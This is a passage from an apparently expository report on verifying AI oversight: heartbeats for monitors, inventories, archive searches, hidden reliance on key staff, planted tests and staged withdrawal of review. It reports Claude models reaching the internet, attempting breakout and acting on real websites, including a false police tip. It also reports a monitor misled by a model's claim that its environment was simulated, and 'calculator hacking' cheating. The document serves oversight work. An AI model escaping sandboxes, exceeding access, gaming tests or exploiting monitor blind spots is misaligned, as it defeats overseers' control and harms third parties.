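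The discovery led to a month of emergency work. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. It built a monitor to detect when a model unexpectedly gains internet access or tries to break out. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents.

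On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, in which models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier incidents and their impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

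Even a simple error can go unnoticed for months. On 18 July, during a test, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. If so, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the error. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, which had nothing to do with Anthropic's oversight.

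Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's own accounts. METR has agreed to investigate the cybersecurity incidents independently, with wide access to records and staff.

### Proving that a monitor is working

The simplest defence against a silent failure is a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor sends regularly, such as every minute. A separate system raises an alarm if several signals in a row fail to arrive. Grid operators have moved towards this kind of check since 2003. An order by FERC, the US energy regulator, describes proposed standards that would require regional coordinators to have a separate monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails.

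When FirstEnergy's support staff restarted the server at 15:08, the diagnostics confirmed that every expected process was running, including the alarm program, which was still frozen. A heartbeat that showed only that the program was running would have looked healthy too. A heartbeat should depend on the monitor doing its job, for example by including the time and result of the last action the monitor checked. It also has to reach the people who rely on the monitor. When FirstEnergy's servers failed, they automatically paged only the support staff.

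The system that checks for the heartbeat can also fail, and so can any system added to watch it. One solution is to let the agent act only while it keeps receiving fresh signals from the monitor. If the monitor or the connection fails, the agent then stops even if nobody notices the failure. The drawback is that a brief network fault also stops the agent, and stopping can be harmful in some systems.

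Known test cases check more than a heartbeat does. Staff send a harmless imitation of a dangerous action along the same route as real ones, then confirm that the monitor blocks it and that the alarm reaches a person. The neighbouring utility's phone calls were in effect an unplanned test case for FirstEnergy, because they were about a known event that should have produced an alarm.

One successful test shows that the route works, but is weak evidence of how well the monitor detects danger. A monitor whose catch rate has fallen from 90% to 50% will still pass a single test half the time. If it had to catch at least eight of ten different test cases, it would pass only about 5% of the time, while a monitor that still catches 90% would pass 93% of the time. As with the held-out attacks on auto mode, the result applies only to the kinds of danger in the tests, and staff need to replace the cases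 regularly.

Neither method would have helped with Anthropic's cybersecurity tests as they were set up. Those tests had no monitor to send a heartbeat, and a test case sent through another product's monitor would have passed.

### Listing what nobody monitors

Finding a missing monitor requires an inventory of every place where an AI system runs. For each place, the inventory should record which monitor covers it, who receives the alarms and when someone last tested the whole route from monitor to recipient. Blank entries show where oversight may be missing or untested.

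Anthropic's experience suggests that effort alone will not prevent gaps in oversight. In April 2026, well before it discovered the incidents, it began a company-wide push to strengthen its security, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also extended its monitoring of agents that staff used. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". People may have thought of the tests as a safety measure and overlooked the need for safeguards on the tests themselves. The tests also ran on a partner's systems, where each company could assume that the other was watching.

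An inventory will be wrong wherever the people who fill it in are mistaken. Before July, Anthropic would presumably have listed the faulty test environments as having no internet access, which would have made the lack of monitoring look acceptable. It now asks partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. A company can also compare its inventory with records kept for other purposes, such as bills for computing time or logs of network traffic. If a model has used computing time that doesn't match any entry, the inventory has a gap. This comparison fails when the other records are also incomplete, or when a partner keeps them and doesn't share them.

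### Searching old records with newer monitors

When a company discovers a lapse in oversight, it needs to know what happened while nobody was watching. If it has kept its records, it can run newer monitors over them, which can show when the lapse began and whom to warn.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A quick first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. Human reviewers spending two minutes on each record would have needed more than 300,000 hours, so a search of this size has to rely on AI for most of its judgements.

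The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but a search that detected only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also designed the search after learning about these incidents, so it may be better at finding them than at finding something unfamiliar. And a search for serious incidents can leave milder ones for later, like those Anthropic disclosed in October.

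Newer monitors can also have blind spots. Anthropic tested several on the first three incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, while the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact missed one because it relied on the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. Rerunning this monitor on the archive would repeat the mistake. A monitor that checked the network logs could detect the internet connection whatever the model had written, provided someone had kept the logs.

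## Finding hidden dependence on particular people

An inventory of monitors might record that alarms go to a team of six, but it won't record that only one person on the team knows which alarms are safe to ignore, or that another restarts a stuck process every few days without telling anyone. Managers often learn about such work only when the person who does it is away.

### Work that no procedure contains

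Suppose a procedure tells reviewers to refuse any command that could delete live customer data. A coding agent often runs a clean-up command that is dangerous only if a certain setting is on. An experienced reviewer checks the setting first and usually approves the command. A newcomer who follows the procedure will refuse every clean-up until the disk fills. A newcomer who copies the experienced reviewer's approvals without knowing about the setting will eventually approve a clean-up that deletes customer data.

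Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, calls people's assumptions about how work should be done "work-as-imagined" and what they do "work-as-done". The two never match perfectly, because nobody can write exact instructions without knowing the exact conditions in which people will follow them. People who plan their own work soon notice a mismatch and adjust, but managers who write procedures for others are in a different place at a different time and may get no feedback.

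In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Richard Cook describes the people who do the work as the adaptable element of a complex system. Organisations are often ambiguous about how much risk they will accept for more output, and these people have to resolve that ambiguity. For example, a company may tell reviewers to keep its agents productive and also to stop anything risky, so a reviewer who sees a doubtful command has to decide whether to allow it. Cook warns that if the decision turns out badly, hindsight will make it look like an error or a violation.

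Hollnagel regrets that organisations feel obliged to study how work is actually done ("work-as-done") after an accident but almost never do so when things go right. Managers of an oversight regime with a clean record therefore have little reason to find out what their staff do to keep it that way.

### A ward that seemed to work

The best evidence of how much repair work managers miss comes from nursing. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) describe 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, followed by interviews with 12 nurses. They chose most of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing.

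Tucker and Edmondson saw 194 failures, or about 6.5 per eight-hour shift. Of these, 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medication, and 166 were problems that got in the way of a task, such as missing supplies, broken equipment or wrong information. In 93% of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to continue caring for the patient and took no further action. In the other 7%, the nurse also drew someone's attention to the problem, and even a single phone call counted as doing so. A manager who relied on nurses' reports would have heard about at most 12 of the 166 problems.

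A nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit, including several extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and whoever was responsible for the supply never learned of the shortage.

Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per shift to failures the hospital could have prevented. Nine out of ten nurses observed for a whole shift also stayed late without pay, for an average of 45 minutes. A hospital that measured its nurses' workload from paid hours would have missed this unpaid time, and a company that measures human minutes per operating hour from timesheets could miss unpaid work in the same way.

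Tucker and Edmondson call the result an illusory equilibrium. The ward seems to be in balance because nurses deal with each problem as it appears, but the cause remains, so the problem returns. The constant patching wears nurses out until some leave. The researchers watched nurses patch problems but inferred the long-term effects mainly from interviews, so the link to nurses leaving is less certain.

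About a third of the observation took place at one small hospital, and the observers could easily have missed errors that the nurses themselves didn't notice. The proportions may also differ for people who oversee AI systems, since more of their work leaves a digital trace. But these were good hospitals with dedicated staff, so carelessness doesn't explain the nurses' silence. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reports that the most experienced nurses were especially deft at quick fixes, so a ward can depend most on people whose problems rarely reach its managers.

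### Why people fix things and keep quiet

A quick fix helps the patient immediately, while reporting the cause takes time and mostly benefits other people later. Suppose a problem occurs once a week on a ward with 20 nurses. Working around it takes five minutes, and getting the cause removed takes an hour. The ward recovers that hour in 12 weeks. But if the nurses share the problem equally, each encounters it once every 20 weeks, so the nurse who spends the hour needs more than four and a half years to recover it.

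Social pressure discourages reporting too. Of the nurses interviewed, 70% believed their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions alone. Asking for help could look like incompetence, so nurses tended to ask people they were close to rather than those best placed to correct the problem. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies* cites an earlier paper by Tucker and colleagues, which found that nurses who reported small failures risked being seen as "complainers". Some nurses had also stopped making suggestions because nobody acted on them.

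Fixing a problem alone can also be satisfying. Seven of nine nurses said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle. An engineer who gets a broken monitor working at midnight may feel the same, and may get more praise than a colleague who prevented a similar fault months earlier.

### Shops without cashiers

Customers of an automated service know even less about such work than a hospital manager does. In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, people take what they want and leave without going through a checkout. Cameras and sensors track what they take, and software produces the receipt.

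In May 2023 The Information reported that over 1,000 Amazon workers in India were labelling images and video in mid-2022 to train the company's cashier-free checkout system, and that they also double-checked some sales. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, which summarises that reporting, says the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50.

The story spread widely online in April 2024, when Amazon announced that it was removing the system from its larger US grocery shops. Amazon said reports that the system relied on people watching remotely were "erroneous". It said that its staff labelled data to improve the software but did not watch live video to generate receipts.

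Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024) in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* that staff had labelled a large share of early sales in the bigger shops as training data, but not while the system was generating the receipts. He thought 700 per 1,000 "sounds high" and probably combined different kinds of work. He confirmed that people check some receipts when the software has low confidence, but said the share was small and would not give a number.

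These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon denied that people watched live video, but not that they reviewed recordings before customers got their receipts. Amazon also said the share of sales requiring human review had fallen since 2022, which implies that some sales did require it.

The main disagreement is over how many of the 700 reviews were needed to produce receipts. If all 700 were for training, the shops could have kept running without the reviewers, although the software would have improved more slowly. If they were needed for receipts, most customers could have received late or inaccurate receipts on the first day without reviewers. The published figures don't settle this because they don't separate the two kinds of review.

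Amazon has since decided to close its own Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops, saying it had not found the right economic model for them. But Just Walk Out still operates in more than 360 locations run by other companies. Those companies could ask Amazon what share of receipts people check before customers receive them, and what happens to those receipts if the reviewers are unavailable.

### The truck factor

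Software developers use the term "truck factor" for the smallest number of people who would have to leave a project, or be hit by a truck, before it was in serious trouble. In 1994, before developers had named this kind of risk, a user of the programming language Python reported that some businesses were wary of it because they didn't know if it would survive without its creator, Guido van Rossum.

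Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate it from a project's history of changes. They score each developer's knowledge of each file as

score = 3.293 + 1.098F + 0.164D − 0.321 ln(1 + A)

where F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, D is the number of changes the developer made to it, and A is the number of changes everyone else made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file. The algorithm removes the developer who is an author of the most files, checks how many files still have an author, and repeats this until fewer than half do. The number of developers it has removed is the truck factor.

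Of 133 popular projects, 34% had a truck factor of one and 31% had a truck factor of two. The core of the Linux operating system had the highest, at 57. The result can depend heavily on which files researchers count. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers included thousands of installation recipes written by volunteers, but only two without them. A monitoring team could make the same mistake by counting dozens of people who have each added one simple rule, even though only two understand the software that applies the rules.

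The researchers then asked developers whether the results were right. Among projects with a clear answer, developers at least partly agreed in 84% that the algorithm had identified the main authors, but in only 53% that losing those people would cause trouble. Most of those who disagreed said that others could take over. Some also complained that the formula gives too much credit to whoever created a file. Under the formula, someone who created a file and changed it once remains an author until a colleague has changed it 12 times.

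Later studies examined what happens when all of a project's key developers leave. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) found that 16% of 1,932 popular projects had lost all their key developers, and that 41% of those survived by attracting at least one new one. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, many of them smaller, and found that 90% had lost all their key developers at least once and only 27% of those had recovered.

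The studies' different definitions may explain part of the gap between 16% and 90%. The 2019 study counted developers as gone only if someone else was still changing the project at least a year after their last change. The 2024 study seems to have counted any developer who was inactive for a year as gone, which would include people who had finished a small project. A low truck factor is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting that a project will collapse.

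In the 2019 study, people who had taken over abandoned projects said their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. A company can remove the second obstacle in advance by giving at least two people the access needed for every repair.

Authorship is a weaker sign of knowledge when AI writes the code. If an engineer accepts a repair an agent wrote, the project's history may list the engineer as its author, even if they could not make it themselves. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) studies how AI-written code affects estimates of the truck factor.

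### A monitoring team of six

The same method works for repairs to a monitor. Suppose a monitor needs 20 kinds of repair, such as adjusting a threshold or adding rules for a new tool. In one month, a team of six makes 100 repairs. Ana makes 45, Ben makes 35 and the other four make 20 between them. Ana has experience with 12 kinds of repair and Ben with ten, including six that they share. The other four have experience with eight kinds between them.

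| Who is away | Kinds of repair that someone present has done | Share of all 20 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 100% |
| Ana | 16 | 80% |
| Ben | 18 | 90% |
| Ana and Ben | 8 | 40% |

The algorithm removes Ana first because she has done the most kinds, then removes Ben, and stops because fewer than half of the kinds are left. The team's truck factor is two. The team is small enough that a manager could also check every pair by hand.

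The team manages fairly well when either Ana or Ben takes a holiday, because each can cover much of the other's work. If each is away one working day in ten and their absences are independent, both will be away only two or three days a year. But the same flu could keep them both at home, or a competitor could hire them both.

The coverage model used earlier for monitors gives a rough estimate of the damage. For the fast-changing agent, staff closed 30% of the gaps in the monitor each week, which kept its coverage at 75%. If Ana and Ben leave and the other four keep making repairs at their usual pace, they will close only 6% of the gaps each week. Coverage will fall to 61% after three weeks and eventually settle at about 38%.

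The other four might speed up. Ana and Ben may make most of the repairs because they are quicker, not because nobody else can. But a colleague who made a repair once with Ana's help might not manage it alone. The truck factor uses experience as a measure of ability, so it can overstate or understate how much the team depends on particular people.

### Tracing a month of interventions

To find this dependence, a company can start by going through a month of refusals, corrections, answers and repairs, and recording who noticed each problem, who decided what to do and who made the change. These may be three different people, and a software project's history usually shows only who made the change. It can therefore miss an engineer who never edits the monitor but is the only person who can tell when it is wrong.

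The next step is to compare the records with observed work. Tucker and Spear (2006), in *Operational Failures and Interruptions in Hospital Nursing*, collected minute-by-minute data on what 11 nurses did at six hospitals. A company could observe its overseers this way for a few shifts. Suppose observers see 50 repairs and find only 20 of them in the team's work log. If the log holds 100 repairs for the month, the true number is probably nearer 250. Treating the 50 as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 190 to 360.

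Fixes without tickets often leave traces elsewhere. Staff can look for changes to the monitor's rules that have no matching ticket, commands typed directly into a live system, and private messages asking one person for help. Scripts that run automatically under someone's personal account deserve particular attention because they may stop when that person leaves and the company closes the account.

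Several of these methods are worth using together. A review cited in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory found that different methods of monitoring patient safety overlap very little in the problems they detect. If the same is true of AI oversight, a company that finds nothing in its tickets should still check its messages and watch people work.

When someone is on leave, a manager can also check whether repairs take longer, unfinished work builds up or colleagues start approving things they would normally have asked about. A burst of repairs after the person returns suggests that the work was waiting for them. Serious harms are usually too rare for a two-week absence to affect their number.

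Managers should also check whether the person kept helping while away. One nurse in Tucker and Edmondson's study finished a 12-hour shift at 7 pm, then woke and phoned the ward at 4 am with something she had forgotten to pass on. Similarly, if an engineer answers questions while on holiday, the team can look less dependent on them than it is.

Leave can also hide how much a system depends on someone. People tend to go away in quiet periods, after finishing urgent repairs and writing notes for whoever covers for them. Their colleagues may work harder for a fortnight than they could sustain. A permanent departure removes some of these distortions, and the questions colleagues ask in the following months show which knowledge has gone. But by then it may be too late to recover that knowledge, which is one reason to plan absences of key staff as experiments.

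### Reasons to hide a workaround

All of this works better if staff cooperate, and they may have good reasons not to. A workaround may break a rule, such as one that requires a second person to approve changes. Staff may also fear that managers will ban the workaround without fixing the problem it solved. The only person who can do a job may feel more secure in it, and writing down the method would remove that security.

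If people expect managers to judge their performance by a log that names them, some will record trivial repairs to look busy and others will hide repairs that reveal their own mistakes. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the log out of performance reviews and reporting results by kind of repair rather than by person. It can also ask each team member what would go wrong if they were away for a month, which lets them describe a workaround without admitting a fault.

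Tucker and Edmondson also recommend that managers value the "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and tells both the manager and the department responsible. They noticed that managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were physically present on the ward. The manager of a team spread over several time zones would need a substitute, such as regularly sitting in on shift handover calls.

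Some knowledge is never recorded. A developer who responded to the 2016 truck-factor survey said the real worry is losing institutional memory, which no automatic system can measure unless all communication in a project is public. For example, a reviewer may refuse a command because it resembles one that caused trouble two years ago. The log will show the refusal but not the memory that prompted it, and the reviewer may not think to mention it.

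Hollnagel calls work-as-done a moving target because conditions, demands and resources keep changing. If a new version of the agent needs different repairs, Ana's and Ben's knowledge may matter less and another colleague's more. The company would then have to trace the work again, even if nobody had joined or left the team.

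## Testing a regime by withdrawing intervention

Records of an oversight regime show how an AI system behaves while people are helping it, so even a careful trace of Ana's and Ben's repairs gives only an estimate of what would happen without them. A company can find out directly by running a withdrawal test, in which it withholds some intervention for a limited time and watches the result.

Withdrawal tests range from replaying old logs, which puts no customer at risk, to switching off a live service. Before any live test, the organisers should choose what to measure, write down the reading at which they will stop, and check that the overseers can quickly take over again.

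### Replaying old cases without the corrections

The safest test replays sessions in which a person intervened. Staff take the log up to the point where the person refused or corrected something, omit the intervention, and let the agent continue in a copy of its environment. This measures how many interventions prevented harm and how many only expressed a preference.

OpenAI uses a similar method to predict how a new model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When one became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, they had predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

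The replay was less good at predicting rates. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a form of cheating, per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Overall, its forecasts for that model were no better than assuming the rates were unchanged from the previous model. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the real one, such as in tools whose answers depend on stored data. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

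When staff replay an agent's work with only the last correction removed, the agent still starts from work that earlier corrections kept in good order. The replay therefore measures the value of one intervention, which may be much less than the value of having overseers at all. It also leaves out cases in which someone should have intervened but did not. A replay is easy to stop as long as the copy of the agent cannot send real emails or change live data.

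### A sandbox with nobody on call

Testers can have an agent do a whole job in a sandbox without answering its questions or fixing its mistakes. This measures the agent's neglect tolerance and shows what it does when a request goes unanswered, such as waiting, guessing, or looking for an approach that doesn't need permission.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents this way. The agents choose tools through the same interfaces as in live use, but tools that would read or change stored data return invented answers. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests have caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the software that interprets them.

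Nubank still evaluates its agents on live traffic because the simulation doesn't reproduce what happens after an agent calls a tool. For example, it could show that an agent requested a card cancellation, but not what the cancellation did to the customer's account. The simulation also needs constant upkeep to match the live system, so it can go out of date, as a monitor can.

Organisers should count any help that staff give during the run. If an engineer restarts a crashed sandbox overnight, the agent did not run unaided that night. The sandbox should also shut down automatically if the agent reaches a real system, because Anthropic has found that a supposedly sealed environment may be connected to the internet.

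### Planted tests in live work

A planted test leaves the overseers in place and checks whether they would stop a dangerous action. Anthropic's experiment did this safely by changing only the text of a prompt, and testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. When screeners reported something suspicious, it immediately showed them whether the threat was a projection. If so, they examined the bag again without the added image.

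A screener's score is unreliable after only a few images because some images are much harder than others. Buser and colleagues measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, need at least 0.8. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images in the first half-year and 324 in the last, because average scores had risen and screeners differed less. Scores may have risen because the screeners improved or because they learned to recognise the images.

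The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners caught 79% of these in 1,184 covert tests, a lower rate than for projected images. But screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item. Planted tests therefore seem better for comparing reviewers or tracking changes than for estimating how many real dangers people catch.

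Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, report that about one projected threat image in six has a visible flaw that makes it look fake, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in a tray. They estimate from an experiment with 83 screeners that removing the badly aligned images would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The flaws appeared in about 45% of images of loose items in trays but only 7% of images of bags, so choosing better backgrounds would remove many of them. A company testing AI overseers could likewise base its planted commands on real incidents and put them in sessions where an agent could plausibly propose them.

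Planting tests also changes how often reviewers see apparent dangers. If one real command in 10,000 is dangerous and the company plants one in every 100, reviewers see about 100 times as many. Airports project fake threats into X-ray images partly for this effect, because people miss rare targets. But the catch rate is then measured with planted tests in place, and it may fall if the company stops planting them. Buser and colleagues add that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume that a bag is safe once the system says it contains no projection. They recommend continuing covert tests for this reason.

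The software should end a planted test by revealing it as soon as the reviewer answers, before anyone starts an emergency response.

### How many planted tests are enough

Suppose overseers pass n independent tests without a miss. If their true miss rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

95% upper limit on the miss rate = 3/n

This is the rule of three, and the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. It applies to any kind of failure. After 300 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300, and one that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance. A company would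 need about 100,000 clean trials to rule out rates above 0.003%, the level at which Williams and colleagues aimed to detect new misbehaviour.

The upper limit is not a best estimate, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as one in later calculations can backfire. They recommend including what is already known about the risk. Suppose experience with similar monitors counts as about 20 tests with two misses. After 100 tests of a new monitor with no misses, the combined estimate is 2 in 120, or 1.7%, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3%.

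Requiring a perfect score can also cause good overseers to fail. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 97% of dangerous commands, and the company wants to show that they catch more than 90%. Under all three designs in the table, reviewers who catch only 90% have at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Planted tests | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a 90% catch rate | Chance of passing with a 97% catch rate |
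|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 41% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 72% |
| 103 | 5 | 4.8% | 91% |

With 29 tests, good reviewers would fail more often than they passed. The company should therefore run 103 tests if it can, and set the number of allowed misses before it starts.

If 20 developers each answer 100 prompts a day and one prompt in 100 is a planted test, the team will complete 103 tests in just over five working days. A single developer would need about five months. The company can soon learn how well the team does on average, but it will take much longer to find out which developers are missing things.

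### Cutting review in steps

None of the tests so far removes real oversight from live work. The best precedent for removing it gradually is a series of tests on EBR-II, a small sodium-cooled reactor that Argonne National Laboratory ran in Idaho. On 3 April 1986, with the reactor at full power, operators switched off the pumps that pushed coolant through the core. Low flow would normally have triggered a scram, an automatic shutdown that rapidly inserts control rods, but the staff had bypassed that response. As the reactor heated up, its materials expanded, which weakened the chain reaction. Argonne reports that the temperature settled near its normal operating level within ten minutes. In a second test that day, operators stopped the flow that carried heat to the steam plant, and the reactor again shut itself down.

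Idaho National Laboratory's short history says that operators took the shutdown systems "out of service". But in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, the engineers Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987) explain that they bypassed only the usual triggers for loss of flow, and added an automatic shutdown in case the core became too hot. They also cut power to the motors that could pull control rods out, though the rods could still drop in, because a rod withdrawn by mistake could have overwhelmed the reactor's natural response. In the second test, the normal shutdown triggers stayed on.

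The engineers had worked up to this through 19 loss-of-flow tests, beginning in May 1985 at 16.7% of full power. After each test they compared the measured temperatures with their predictions and resolved any differences before going on. Written procedures set the limits for each test and the steps operators should take if a reading exceeded them. The last tests needed higher fuel limits than usual, so the engineers first heated samples in furnaces and ran a special fuel assembly in the reactor until it failed.

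The tests showed that the reactor was passively stable only after a gradual loss of flow. In the most severe test, the pumps took about 95 seconds to stop because the engineers had kept them connected to spinning generators. The engineers calculated that a sudden stop at high power would still have required an automatic shutdown.

Withdrawal tests can cause the harm they are meant to detect. In 1955, Argonne staff tested an earlier reactor, EBR-I, with the coolant flow stopped and the automatic shutdown disconnected, and part of the core melted. The Chernobyl crew were also running a test when their reactor exploded. *The Integral Fast Reactor* (Till, 1987) contrasts that disaster with the successful test at EBR-II 23 days earlier. Unlike the Chernobyl reactor, EBR-II had a stabilising natural response, and its engineers had checked this at low power and kept a backup safeguard.

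A company could copy this approach by reducing review of an agent's low-stakes work, such as changes to internal documents. It might choose some projects at random and review all of the agent's changes, then half, then a quarter, while keeping full review on the other projects for comparison. Monitors would still block irreversible actions throughout. Auditors who did not know which projects had less review would check the finished work in both groups. The company would restore full review if errors passed a limit, or if they differed from its prediction and it could not explain why.

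This test measures how quickly errors increase as people review less of the work. It can miss failures that occur only in high-stakes work. An agent that writes good internal documents with little review may still make serious mistakes when it edits a customer database. Staff may also check work informally to protect their projects, so the company should ask them to log any extra checks.

### How long a withdrawal should last

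A test that ends before problems have time to develop will look like a success. The correction model can help choose how long the test should run. The table shows the typical deviation of three systems after correction stops, with random shocks included. Each system had a typical deviation of 1 while staff were correcting it, and the safety limit is 10.

| Days without correction | Passively stable (a = −0.2) | Slow growth (a = 0.2) | Fast growth (a = 0.8) |
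|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 9.7 | Far beyond the limit |

After one day, slow growth is hard to tell from passive stability. After three days, the typical deviation under slow growth is twice as large as under passive stability, although both systems are still well inside the limit. The shocks are random, so a single project could easily mislead. With eight independent projects, a three-day test would detect slow growth about 86% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the organisers would not have to wait a week for a failure. They should measure the deviation several times a day and stop early if it reaches, say, 5, because a fast-growing system would typically pass the safety limit before the third day.

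Other failures arrive independently at a steady rate and come without such warning. If the average grace period is G days, the probability of seeing no failure in a test of t days is e^(−t/G). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the test must last about three times the average grace period. Regime B, whose first harm would come after about seven hours on average, needs a test of about 22 hours. A company that wanted to show an average grace period of at least two weeks would need six weeks without a failure.

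It could instead run six similar systems for a week each, but only if the chance of failure doesn't depend on how long the overseers have been away. If faults build up, restoring correction after each week resets the process, and a failure that takes ten days to develop won't appear.

### Sending key people away

A planned absence tests whether the rest of a team can do one member's work. Suppose Ana leaves the monitoring team for two weeks. The manager records which repairs her colleagues complete, how long they take, and what they leave for her return. The company also suspends her accounts, which reveals any scripts running under her name.

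Ana's two-week absence may be too short to test rare repairs. If one kind of repair comes up once a month on average, there is about a 63% chance that nobody will need it while she is away. Her colleagues can practise those repairs on a copy of the monitor. Ordinary leave can be a misleading test because people prepare for it, so the manager could tell the team that Ana will be away sometime this quarter without giving the date.

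One person outside the team should be able to reach Ana in an emergency. If her colleagues need her, the manager should end the test for that task and record the call as a finding. The company should test Ben's absence separately before sending both away, since the other four have experience with only eight of the 20 kinds of repair.

### Switching a service off on purpose

Google has used deliberate outages to find hidden dependence on Chubby, a service that lets programs on many computers agree on, for example, which of them is in charge. The worldwide version of Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways users noticed. By 2006, Google was already reviewing teams' plans for using Chubby and advising them not to rely on it too heavily, but its engineers still tended to treat Chubby as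 if it were always available.

Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its book on running online services, describes the solution. Chubby has an availability target. If real failures have not brought its availability down to that target in a given quarter, engineers deliberately take it offline. This exposes unreasonable dependencies soon after a team adds them, when they are easier to remove. Google does not publish how many it has found, so the case for the practice rests on its engineers' judgement.

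The target also limits how much disruption the test can cause. A service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for about 13 minutes in a 90-day quarter. If real failures have used up three of those minutes, the service can still meet its target after a ten-minute planned outage. A company could set a similar target for answers from its human overseers, then occasionally withhold all answers for a short time.

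Such an outage would show whether the company's AI systems stop safely and which other services depend on the overseers, but a ten-minute outage would not show whether a monitor goes out of date after a month without repairs. The overseers will also have a backlog to clear when service resumes. Suppose the team of 70, which can clear 140 requests a minute and normally receives 100, stops answering for half an hour. It will return to 3,000 waiting requests and need another 75 minutes to clear them. To limit this backlog, the organisers should reduce the number of active systems before the test.

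Some regimes should never be tested with a full outage. Removing regime B's overseers for a day would cause about three harms, while planted tests and a sandbox could reveal much of the same dependence without causing any. A full outage makes sense only if earlier tests suggest that the system will stop safely, and if the company can reverse the damage should those tests prove wrong.

### Nights, weekends and staff cuts

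Intervention also falls when nobody is running a test. Fewer overseers work at night, at weekends and on public holidays, and companies sometimes cut staff. These natural experiments cost nothing extra, and some are more severe than anything a company would plan. The San Francisco blackout, for instance, tested Waymo's remote staff.

But other things change at the same time. Agents may have less or different work at weekends. Errors made on Saturday may be discovered only on Monday, so a company should count them by when they happened. A company may cut its staff because its AI system has improved, and the remaining staff may compensate for a while. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than they changed when a new model replaced it. It is hard to say why, partly because the model's standing instructions also changed.

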